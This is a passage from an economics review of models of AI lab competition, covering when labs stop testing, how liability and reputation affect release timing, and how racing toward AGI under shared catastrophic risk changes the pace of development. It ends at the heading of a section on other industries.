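*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains that the statisticians Dalal and Mallows derived the same formula for software bugs in 1988. In the paper's simulated example, a program has 1,250 bugs, and catching one before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The team should stop after 82 days, with about 260 bugs left. If each catch saved the full cost of a day's testing, the team should go on for about 160 days and leave about 50. Under the full rule, a team that has found more bugs so far should test longer, since more probably remain. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing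 Software* (1990), by the same statisticians, says the costs of testing can include a lost "economic initiative", so the idea that competitors shorten testing dates back to at least 1990.

Under this rule, a threat shortens testing only if longer testing makes the threat worse. If the challenger would take the same $1 billion whenever the lab released, the lab would have no reason to hurry. What a challenger might do next year also matters little. If the lab knows that its only challenger is six months behind, it can test for the full 4.6 months, as a secure lab would. If the challenger is three months behind, the lab tests for three months and releases at a risk of 4.5%. A funded newcomer with no product is therefore unlikely to shorten a leader's testing, even if it affects the leader's research plans. A rival level with the leader is far more likely to do so. If the expected cost of being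 overtaken reached $0.9 billion a month, the lab in the example would not test at all.

### Release now or test first

The rule treats the threat as a fixed monthly chance, but a rival also chooses when to release and may respond to what the first lab does. Choi and colleagues model that choice with two labs and two periods. In the first period, each lab either releases its model or tests it. Releasing a model reveals whether it is safe. A safe model stays on sale. If the model is unsafe, it causes harm, the lab pays for part of that harm (its liability), and the model comes off the market before the second period. Testing catches an unsafe model with some probability and never flags a safe one. A lab that tests its model and finds no problem can release it in the second period.

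Suppose first that a lab has no competitors and values two periods equally. A safe model earns it 100 a period, an unsafe one costs it 450, and the chance of a flaw is 20%. If the lab releases immediately, it makes 80 − 90 = −10 on average in the first period and 80 in the second, when an unsafe model would be off the market, for a total of 70. If it instead tests in the first period and releases in the second only if the model passes, a perfect test lets it earn 80 on average, so it tests. But if the test catches fewer than 89% of unsafe models, the lab does better to release immediately and learn from its customers whether the model is safe.

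That result depends on the assumption that withdrawing the model stops the harm. If it didn't, releasing immediately would be worth −20 and the lab would never do it. The assumption is more plausible for a model that customers use through the lab's own servers than for one whose weights anyone can download.

The lone lab also skips testing whenever release makes money on average in the first period, which here means whenever its liability is below 400. The quality of the test makes no difference, because any test takes up a whole period of sales. In this model, competition can therefore cause premature release only when the danger is great enough that immediate release loses money on average. This condition is probably too narrow for AI, because labs can adjust testing by a few weeks, and under the stopping rule a threat shortens testing at any level of danger that makes testing worthwhile.

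The lone lab's choice may not be best for society, because the lab ignores the harm it doesn't pay for and the benefit to customers that it can't charge for. Choi and colleagues show that these two errors cancel when liability equals total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the lab's profit. If customers gain as much as the lab does, the lab should bear half the harm, because bearing all of it while receiving only half the benefit would make it too cautious.

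### Why both labs may release too early

The example now includes a second, identical lab. If both labs release at the same time, they split the market equally. A lab that releases one period before its rival keeps more than half the market afterwards, because of advantages such as switching costs. The two models may share flaws, because labs build them in similar ways. The example assumes that testing is perfect and that the correlation is 0.5, so both models are safe 72% of the time, both are unsafe 12% of the time, and only one is unsafe the remaining 16%. The table shows each lab's expected profit, calculated with the formulas of Choi and colleagues.

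| Share kept by the first to release | Both test | Release while the rival tests | Test while the rival releases | Both release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44 | 37.6 | 40.4 | 39 | Both test |
| 60% | 44 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 39 | Both test, or both release |
| 70% | 44 | 48.4 | 29.6 | 39 | Both release |

Both labs always earn more if both test than if neither does. But when the first to release keeps 70% of the market, a lab that releases while the other tests gains 20 points of market share in the 72% of cases where both models are safe. That gain is worth 14.4, more than the 10 the lab loses on average in the first period. Each lab therefore releases without testing, whatever it expects the other to do, even though it would have tested the same model if it had no competitor. Each earns 39, instead of the 44 it would have earned if both had tested.

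When the first to release keeps 60%, the extra share is worth only 7.2, so neither lab would release alone. But if one does release, the other wants to follow, because the two then split the first-period loss and the follower loses only 5 by joining in. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. It can start merely because a lab believes its rival is about to release, and it can persist even though both labs would prefer to stop. A credible promise by each lab to test would prevent it. When the first to release keeps 70%, a promise wouldn't be enough, because each lab would profit by breaking it.

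Fear of missing out depends on the model's assumption that a lab with half the market pays half as much if its product is unsafe. This is reasonable if harm grows with the number of customers, but less so if a single misuse of the product could cause a catastrophe. If an unsafe product cost its maker the full 450 regardless of sales, joining a rival's early release would cost 50 instead of 5. Then, even if the first lab to release kept 70% of the market, only one lab would release early and the other would test.

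The more similar the flaws in two labs' models, the more likely the labs are to race. If one lab's model is safe, a rival's model with similar flaws probably is too, so the lab expects to share the market later and gains more from releasing first. For example, if the first to release keeps 63% of the market, labs with unrelated flaws might both test, but labs with identical flaws would both release.

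Better testing has a less regular effect. When tests are poor, the labs would earn more by both releasing early than by both waiting. With somewhat better tests, they would earn more by both waiting, but each may still have an incentive to release early. Very good tests may lead both to wait, unless the first-mover advantage is large enough. In the table, the labs still race at 70% even though the tests are perfect.

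Qi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a paper marked preliminary, in which labs can release at any moment. A model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the first lab to release takes the larger share of the market. Suppose the gap between the model's quality and its maximum closes at a rate of 50% a month, and a lab discounts the future by 5% a month. A monopolist would release after 4.8 months. If the first lab to release takes 60% of the market, the earliest a lab would rather release first than second is about 1.4 months.

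Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. If labs must stop work on a model once they announce it, they announce it earlier and release a less developed model on the same date as before. But this result assumes that nobody finds or fixes flaws during the wait, whereas the stopping rule assumes that testing does allow flaws to be found or fixed. A compulsory wait might well reduce the risk if labs could repair flaws during it.

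### Letting a rival find the danger

A lab can also learn about its own model by watching what happens to a competitor's. Choi and colleagues find that when the models' flaws are similar enough, labs may wait for each other instead of racing. Suppose the two models are certain to share any flaw, an unsafe model causes a loss of 600, tests catch 75% of flaws and the first to release keeps 60%. A lab that releases alone earns 8, while its rival, which can wait to see whether disaster strikes, earns 32. If neither releases early, each earns about 14. Both therefore wait, although together they would earn 40 if one released early and only 27.5 if neither did.

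Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging it by the labs' joint profit, but outsiders may benefit from the delay. In this example, if the total harm from an unsafe model is more than about seven times the total benefit of a safe one in one period, society does better when both labs wait.

The same forces favour racing when being first is valuable and waiting when it isn't. Earlier evidence suggested that a lead in AI lasts only a few months and that customers switch suppliers fairly readily, which makes waiting more plausible than talk of a race implies. However, waiting to learn from a rival's release is useful only if that release comes soon. A leader many months ahead would wait a long time for the information, and its followers would benefit more from its mistakes than it would from theirs.

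A firm can also learn from a rival's silence. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that compete to be first with a project that may be bad for all of them, and each may privately discover that it is. A firm in the lead has to consider whether its rivals dropped out because they discovered the project was bad.

Suppose two labs' models have a 20% prior chance of sharing a flaw, and each lab has tested for two months at the original detection rate. A lab that has found nothing puts the chance of a flaw at 8.4%. It also believes that a rival that had found nothing would have a 50% chance of having released by now. The chance of a flaw therefore rises to 13% if the rival has not released and falls to 3.3% if it has, even before any customer has used the rival's model. A rival's release can thus shorten a lab's testing both by taking its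 customers and by making a flaw seem less likely. The release is weaker evidence of safety if the rival tested poorly, so a lab that knows its rival was in a hurry should discount it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues find that firms invest later when bad news is more likely to stay private. Sharing test results would speed up learning, but in a winner-take-all race, firms would use the time saved to invest sooner. They invest as soon as they expect to break even, so the risk at that point is the same whether or not they share results. If labs broke even at a 5% risk, one lab learning alone would need 3.1 months of testing to reach that level, and two labs pooling their results from the same starting point would need 1.6 months. Under the stopping rule, faster detection leaves less risk at release because the lab isn't forced to release as soon as it would break even. The safety gained from better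 testing therefore depends partly on how much competition leads labs to use it to release sooner.

Drug companies seem to learn from each other's failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that firms were more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology dropped out, even though they then had one fewer competitor. Drug companies must report trial results, so their rivals know when a project has failed. AI labs keep unreleased models secret, and a rival that has gone quiet may have found a flaw, run short of chips or not finished yet.

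### Liability

Liability lengthens testing by making a bad release more expensive for the lab. In the stopping rule, the threat triples the monthly cost of delay, so the lab's own loss from a bad release must also triple, from $10 billion to $30 billion, to bring the testing period back to 4.6 months. A smaller increase is enough in the two-lab case where the first to release keeps 70%. If the cost of an unsafe model rises from 450 to 472, the labs can both test, and at 544 each lab tests whatever it expects the other to do.

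How much a court should charge depends on how many firms are racing, according to Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*. In their model, a firm that plans to finish sooner spends less time looking for hidden dangers, so its product is more likely to cause harm. More firms in the race lead each of them to hurry, and higher damages lead them to slow down. For a lone firm, damages equal to the harm give the right incentive. (Choi and colleagues recommend less because their lone lab can't charge customers for the whole benefit, while the one in this model can.) With competition, compensation is no longer enough, because a firm that speeds up ignores the profit it takes from its rivals. The best damages are then

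harm × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *E* / (*e* × *H*)],

where *n* is the number of firms, *E* is what each firm expects to gain from the race, *H* is the expected harm from the product, and *e* is the percentage rise in the chance of harm when a firm works 1% faster. With two firms, *E* equal to *H* and *e* equal to 1, a court should charge twice the harm. If haste has only a quarter of that effect on safety, the court should charge five times the harm, because damages slow a firm only to the extent that haste makes accidents more likely.

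Baumann and Heine treat research and testing as one activity, so their result doesn't show which of the two a firm would cut. It also assumes that firms can pay damages. A lab can't lose more than it owns, so if a potential disaster would already cost it everything, a larger one gives it no more reason to test. Liability therefore works best at preventing harms that are large for the lab but that it could still pay for.

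Medical devices offer some evidence that liability affects releases more than research. Luo and Galasso found that after product liability lawsuits, both the firms that were sued and other firms in the same device category introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow. The finding doesn't show whether the firms tested for longer or abandoned products. Past lawsuits may also affect firms differently from the prospect of being sued. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a brief on the same research, notes that two earlier studies linked a higher risk of liability to more research and patenting.

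A lab can also reduce the cost of testing by releasing in stages. Selling early access to a few trusted customers earns it some revenue while it looks for flaws, so each month of delay costs it less. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers AI that attackers could misuse, with a first stage of release that excludes them. The best combination of liability and timing can be to withhold the system, stage its release or release it at once. A longer first stage supports higher liability, but a very high value of wide availability can justify both a shorter stage and weaker liability.

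### Reputation and the customers who care

A bad release may lose a lab customers as well as expose it to damages, and losing customers matters less when they are less profitable. In Chen and Hua (2015), *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, competition between similar products lowers prices, so a firm gains less from protecting its reputation and stronger legal liability is needed to keep products safe. The effect of adding competitors is less certain, because each firm then gains less from a good reputation but also saves less by cutting back on safety.

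Suppose that $2 billion of the lab's $10 billion loss is damages and $8 billion is future profit. If price competition halves that profit, the lab stands to lose $6 billion. It then tests for 3.6 months instead of 4.6 and releases at a risk of 3.3%, even if no rival is about to overtake it. If it also faces the original threat, it tests for 1.4 months and accepts a 10% risk. Competition can therefore shorten testing in two ways, by making delay more costly and by reducing the future profit the lab has to protect.

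Competition can also give a lab more reason to test, because its customers can switch to a rival after an accident, while a monopolist's customers may stay because they have nowhere else to go. Suppose a monopolist expects $20 billion of future profit and would lose a tenth of it, or $2 billion, after a serious failure. A lab with close rivals might expect only $8 billion but lose three quarters of it, or $6 billion. This fully offsets the pressure to shorten testing only if the loss from a failure grows by at least as large a factor as the cost of delay. If each lab would also pay $2 billion in damages, the total loss doubles from $4 billion to $8 billion, which is enough to offset a doubling in the cost of delay but not the tripling in the original example.

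Customers can also reward testing before anything goes wrong. A bank or hospital may prefer a reliable model next month to an unreliable one today. If a month of testing added $0.2 billion to what such customers would pay over the model's life, it would exactly cancel the threat in the example. But customers must be able to see the testing, or at least its results. In Baumann and Heine's model they can't, so they pay according to how hasty they expect firms to be in general. A firm that is more careful than expected gets no higher price, which leaves liability as its only financial reason for care. Outside audits could change that by showing which labs had tested well.

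Reputation also gives a lab the most reason to prevent flaws that customers notice and can trace to it. Customers easily notice unreliable code. But when a model helps a criminal, the people harmed may never have bought it, and the lab loses little business if its customers don't mind the harm. Competition could therefore make models more dependable while doing much less to prevent misuse.

### What a leader has to lose

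A leader usually has more to lose from a scandal than a newcomer does, but size alone does not make it test longer. If a lab is three times as large in every respect, an accident costs it three times as much, and so does each month of delay. The two effects cancel, so the testing period stays the same. A lab tests longer when it has a large business that a scandal would damage but a delay would not. Google is the clearest example, because losing a tenth of one year's operating profit from its services division would cost it about $12 billion, however little the new model earned.

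The replacement effect also makes a secure leader more patient about testing, because its current model keeps earning money during a delay. Suppose a new model would earn $0.3 billion a month and replace an old one that earns $0.2 billion. Each month of delay costs the leader only the difference, $0.1 billion, so it tests for 4.6 months. A newcomer with the same new model and nothing else to sell loses the whole $0.3 billion. It would test for 2.4 months if an accident cost it as much as it would cost the leader. If an accident would cost it only $4 billion, it would test for about two and a half weeks and release the model at a 15% risk of an accident.

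The threat of entry makes the leader less patient. If a challenger is about to make its old model worthless, the leader loses the full value of the new one by delaying, as a newcomer does. A leader that expects to be overtaken whatever it does also has less future profit to protect, so it may test even less than one that expects to stay in front. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect among participants who were losing, who chose the unsafe option more often.

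Experts on AI risk expect both the pursuit of profit and the fear of an accident to influence release decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them. Their comments on competition include predictions that market pressure will push firms to release models even when they think serious harm is likely, and that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Such a backlash could hit every lab, including those that had tested carefully, so a lab that considered only its own losses would still do too little testing to protect the others.

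## Models in which one lab's accident harms every lab

A failure at one lab could harm the others by provoking a backlash from the public and regulators or, at worst, by causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. This shared risk weakens each lab's reason to slow down, because the lab bears only part of the danger it adds. In the stopping example, the lab that faced no threat tested for 4.6 months and accepted a 2% risk of losing $10 billion. If a bad release would also cost two other labs $10 billion each, the three together would want it to test for 6.8 months and release at a risk of 0.7%. But the lab counts only its own loss, so it still stops testing after 4.6 months.

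A lab that holds back is still exposed to a rival's accident. Suppose being first with a new technology is worth 100 to a lab and being second is worth 20. Whoever is first, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both prizes and costs each lab a further *X*. Being first is then worth 90 − 0.1*X* on average, and being second 18 − 0.1*X*. The difference is 72 however large *X* is, so a worse catastrophe doesn't weaken the incentive to be first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same cancellation in a model of when firms deploy advanced AI. In the example, the cancellation depends on the risk being the same no matter who goes first or when. If another year of safety work would halve the risk, waiting would be worth more the larger *X* is, provided the rival waited too.

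In the model of Choi and colleagues, a catastrophe at one lab doesn't harm the others, so a lab could wait for a rival to discover the danger. Waiting doesn't protect a lab if the danger threatens everyone.

Formal work on this problem in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, as described in the draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each team gives up some performance for safety, and the team with the best remaining performance wins. Disaster then follows with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a follower that gives up nothing for safety can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win, so its victory ends in disaster at least 70% of the time. With a bigger lead, it could choose a higher safety level.

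### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

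This is probably partly because a firm's own safety work matters most if that firm wins. Each of two equal firms wins half the time, but each of ten wins only a tenth of the time. Extra speed can help a firm beat any rival that would otherwise have won, so its value falls less as the number of firms grows.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it, but the firms still race. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

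As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI is then worth 70 − 90 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, a firm that stays out expects to lose 90. If it races against one equal rival, it wins half the time and expects to lose only 55. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did, since each would then get zero. It is also stable for both to stop, because a firm that was sure its rival had stopped would not start again alone.

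In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Past a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for fewer, better-resourced firms in some circumstances.

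The finding about commitments matters most for a leader. If one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can gain. In this model, a leader that expects its rivals to take full advantage of any restraint is too pessimistic.

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted system, so a developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival can loosen its own restrictions and gain strength without adding any danger. All the developers end up at the same level,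 and the one that most wants to win determines that level.

A single developer would be safer than several. Two is the most dangerous number, as long as winning is worth no more to each developer than avoiding catastrophe. With more rivals, a slight loosening is less likely to decide the contest, but the developer's own loss in a catastrophe stays the same. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a technology 10% stronger than its only rival gives its owner odds of winning of about four to three. If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe with two developers and 6.1% with three, in the safest outcome they can sustain. If the same 10% edge gave odds of 17 to 1, the risk with two developers would be 42%. In this example, the risk depends far more on how much a small lead improves the odds of winning than on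 whether there are two developers or three.

### Staying behind a safety threshold

Each lab in these models makes a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change their speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. Prompted by several AI leaders' recent call to pace frontier AI development, they ask whether firms that care only about profit could do so without government help.

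A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the existing system is still too capable. Before any disaster, firm 1 earns

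e^(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Its profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate *β*.

In an example with *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2 and time in years, suppose safety moves at half the maximum speed, the firms discount future profit at 35% a year, and the yearly disaster rate is the same however far above the threshold they are. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at 30% − 20% = 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, it grows at 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and the firms would prefer it only if the disaster rate were below 5%. If the rate is that low, no equilibrium of the basic model has them staying at the threshold for good.

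A firm that slows down alone gives up more. If it halves its speed while its rival keeps racing, it loses half of *α*, or 15% a year. If the firms are level, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival takes the lead. If the firm is ahead, slowing down reduces the danger only until the rival catches up. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium at any disaster rate up to 15%.

Between 5% and 15%, the firms may either race or keep to the threshold, depending on what they expect of each other. Both would prefer to keep to it, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader would lose about 1.5% of its value by slowing down against a rival that never does, so it keeps racing. Above 15%, the firms do not both keep racing, because a leader gains by keeping to the threshold for a while even if its rival always races. The general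 boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If safety moved at 80% of the maximum speed instead of half, they would fall to 2% and 6%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

If one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, because it adds no danger while it is behind. A leader at the threshold advances at the same rate as safety, and a leader slightly above it pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In some cases the leader races a little further before pausing. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the same rate as safety.

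A leader lets itself be caught only if its lead is small enough. In the example with a 10% disaster rate, a leader at the threshold slows down if it is less than about a year of full-speed work ahead, and the follower then needs up to two years to catch up. With a longer lead, the leader prefers to race and accept the danger. In the 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, by contrast, a large lead let the leader relax, because only the first to finish won anything and so the follower gave up. In this model, the follower earns a profit at every stage and never gives up, and the leader's profit grows with its capability.

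Restraint also fails if the firms start too far above the threshold. At the same 10% rate, evenly matched firms would rather race forever than wait more than about 15 months for safety to catch up. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, and they would pause sooner if they also cared about the harm a disaster did to other people.

### What labs know about each other

Firms can keep to the threshold by each threatening to race if the other departs from it. That works best when a departure is easy to see. Fudenberg and Koh make departures harder to see by adding a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. During the delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival holds back. The rival will race once it finds out, but it can never close the gap because both firms then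 move at the maximum speed.

The table applies their formula to the same example.

| Yearly disaster rate above the threshold | Longest delay at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 8% | 14 months |
| 10% | 26 months |
| 15% or more | Any |

Racing remains an equilibrium outcome however long the delay. The months in the table come from invented growth rates, so they aren't comparable to the real delays at AI labs. But the table shows that secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate, because a few months of delay can then determine whether restraint is possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by giving an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, continuous access to their internal work.

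Knowing a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals that were hostile enough took more risks as they learned more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find two opposing effects of such knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), the published version of their 2022 draft. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut corners to win.

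Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy depends on how surely a small lead wins the race, which the economists call the race's decisiveness. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the slightest lead always wins. According to the draft by Emery and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous only when races are close to that extreme. If luck plays a larger part, most competitors who know where they stand spend much more on safety because cutting corners would gain them little, while those who don't know remain willing to take the risk.

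The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. For plausible parameter values, the risk of disaster is then higher when it depends more on the losers. Trailing competitors cut more corners, and each competitor has a reason to rely on the others' safety work instead of doing its own.

The competitors in that model choose their level of safety once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to each other later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information is valuable only because competitors can respond to it. AI labs can change course every few months, so transparency is probably more useful to them than the one-choice models imply, especially when they are nearly tied. Such labs have the most reason to hurry when they learn how close they are, but they also have the most to gain from checking that the other is holding back.

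### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research and keep to it throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as a single lab's business. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, but a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied wins only 55% of the time.

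Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The model therefore can't show that labs would race this fast, only what a common rule would change if they did and how strong the contest would have to be to explain that pace.

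A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. Gan measures the benefit of another month's delay as the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it reduces this sum by at least the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

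where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The shared risk explains why *r* becomes *Nr*, since each of the *N* labs counts only its own share of the danger. The other term is the value of taking the prize from a rival. With three labs, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the sum is 0.0825, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

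The split of the extra danger between the contest and the shared risk depends on which one Gan removes first.

| Removed first | Chance of catastrophe once it is gone | Part due to the contest | Part due to shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest | 12% | 91% | 9% |
| The shared risk | 33% | 39% | 61% |

The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds. Labs spend 50% of their computing power on research when both forces operate. They would spend 0.33% without the contest, and 3.1% if each counted all the danger from its own research. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Citing the 91% as the contest's contribution would be wrong without also giving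 the order and the assumed chance of catastrophe.

Adding labs makes each of them race harder.

| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The table assumes that labs working at a given pace create the same total danger however many of them there are. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the existing labs may do less research when another enters, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

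One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A smaller cut, to 10%, leaves the others at 46% and the risk at 68%. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business. If the labs are nearly equal and the prize is small, rivals speed up, because one lab's restraint then makes speed more rewarding for the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm, but Gan's results suggest that a leader shouldn't expect its rivals to match its restraint.

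In the model, more safety work without a limit on speed would also leave the risk of catastrophe high. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, will slow the race. Complete openness would work better. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes, however, that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

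### Where the assumptions differ

| Model | What each lab chooses | Can it respond to a rival's progress? | Effect of more labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | How far to loosen restrictions | No | Less danger beyond two |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed or safety | No | More danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Yes | Two labs only |
| Gan | A fixed share of computing power for research | No | More danger |

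The models differ on the effect of the number of labs partly because they treat safety differently. In Polborn's model, one reckless lab makes everyone else's caution useless, so a third lab that behaves like the first two adds no danger. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, another lab leaves each with fewer resources and a smaller chance that its safety work will matter. AI has features of both. A second unsafe system may add little danger if one has already escaped control, but a lab with less money or fewer chips has less to spare for safety.

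Models in which each lab chooses only once probably exaggerate how hard it is to avoid a race, because labs that can't respond to each other can't reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model may understate that difficulty because it includes only two labs. With three or more, each would have to watch all the others, and one that refused to hold back could undo the restraint of the rest.

Two of the models, Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's, fix safety effort and let labs choose how fast to develop capabilities. Their results are therefore about the pace of research, and danger arises when capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge. The other two models let labs cut safety directly, which is closer to shortening the testing period. A lab could follow Fudenberg and Koh's threshold in its research and still test each new model too briefly.

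### If the rival has not entered yet

In all of these models, the rivals are racing from the start. None compares a leader that faces a potential entrant with one that does not, so the effect of a threat of entry has to be inferred from their assumptions.

In the earlier example with a 30% chance of catastrophe, building AGI was worth −20 to a firm, and a rival building it was worth −90. If the leader thinks a newcomer will build it with probability *q*, holding back is worth −90*q*. The leader should therefore go ahead if *q* is above 22%, assuming that its own success would stop the newcomer. So even a newcomer that probably won't build AGI can push the leader into a project it would otherwise avoid.

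But an AI lab can rarely keep others out by being first. If the newcomer would still build its own system after the leader's success, with a separate 30% chance of catastrophe, going ahead is worth −90 + 0.7 × (100 − 90*q*), which beats holding back only if *q* is above 74%. The leader would mostly be adding its own danger to the newcomer's. The argument that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore much weaker when building it first doesn't stop them.

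Gan's formula suggests that even one rival makes a great difference. For a single lab the formula reduces to *r*, so a secure leader would take 69 months, the same as labs under a common rule, while two racing labs would take 28. But the pressure depends on how close the rival is. If a lab is level with its one rival, arriving a month sooner improves its odds of winning the prize enough to raise its expected value by 2.25%. By the same formula, the gain is 1.5% if the lab is a year ahead and 0.35% if it is three years ahead. If the rival has only an even chance of entering, the gain is less than half as large.

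Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, by contrast, a close rival could make a leader more cautious than it would be if it were secure. In the earlier example, a leader whose rival never develops anything gains the full 15% a year by racing instead of keeping to the threshold, so it races at any disaster rate below 15%. Two evenly matched firms that trust each other race only below 5%, because each loses much of its gain from racing when the other races too. At a 10% rate, a secure leader would race, and so would a leader two years ahead of a newcomer, but a leader six months ahead might slow down.

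The two models disagree because they give a secure leader different reasons to hurry. In Gan's model, the leader is certain to win the prize, so speed only gets it the prize sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a more capable system earns more even without a rival. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly as its models improved, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's assumption, though profits can't grow exponentially forever. Gan's model also leaves out what labs earn from customers before the prize is won. Its fall from 69 to 28 months therefore probably overstates how much a first rival would speed up a real leader.

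The effect of entry also depends on the kind of newcomer. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win determines how much danger everyone accepts, so a newcomer would lead existing labs to lower their safety standards only if it had more to gain than they do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve safety in some circumstances, and the Harris School of Public Policy adds that it can encourage private competitors to be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a follower that is not very capable holds off using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If newcomers in AI behave the same way, a leading lab has time to see whether one is catching up before it needs to take more risks itself.

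## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

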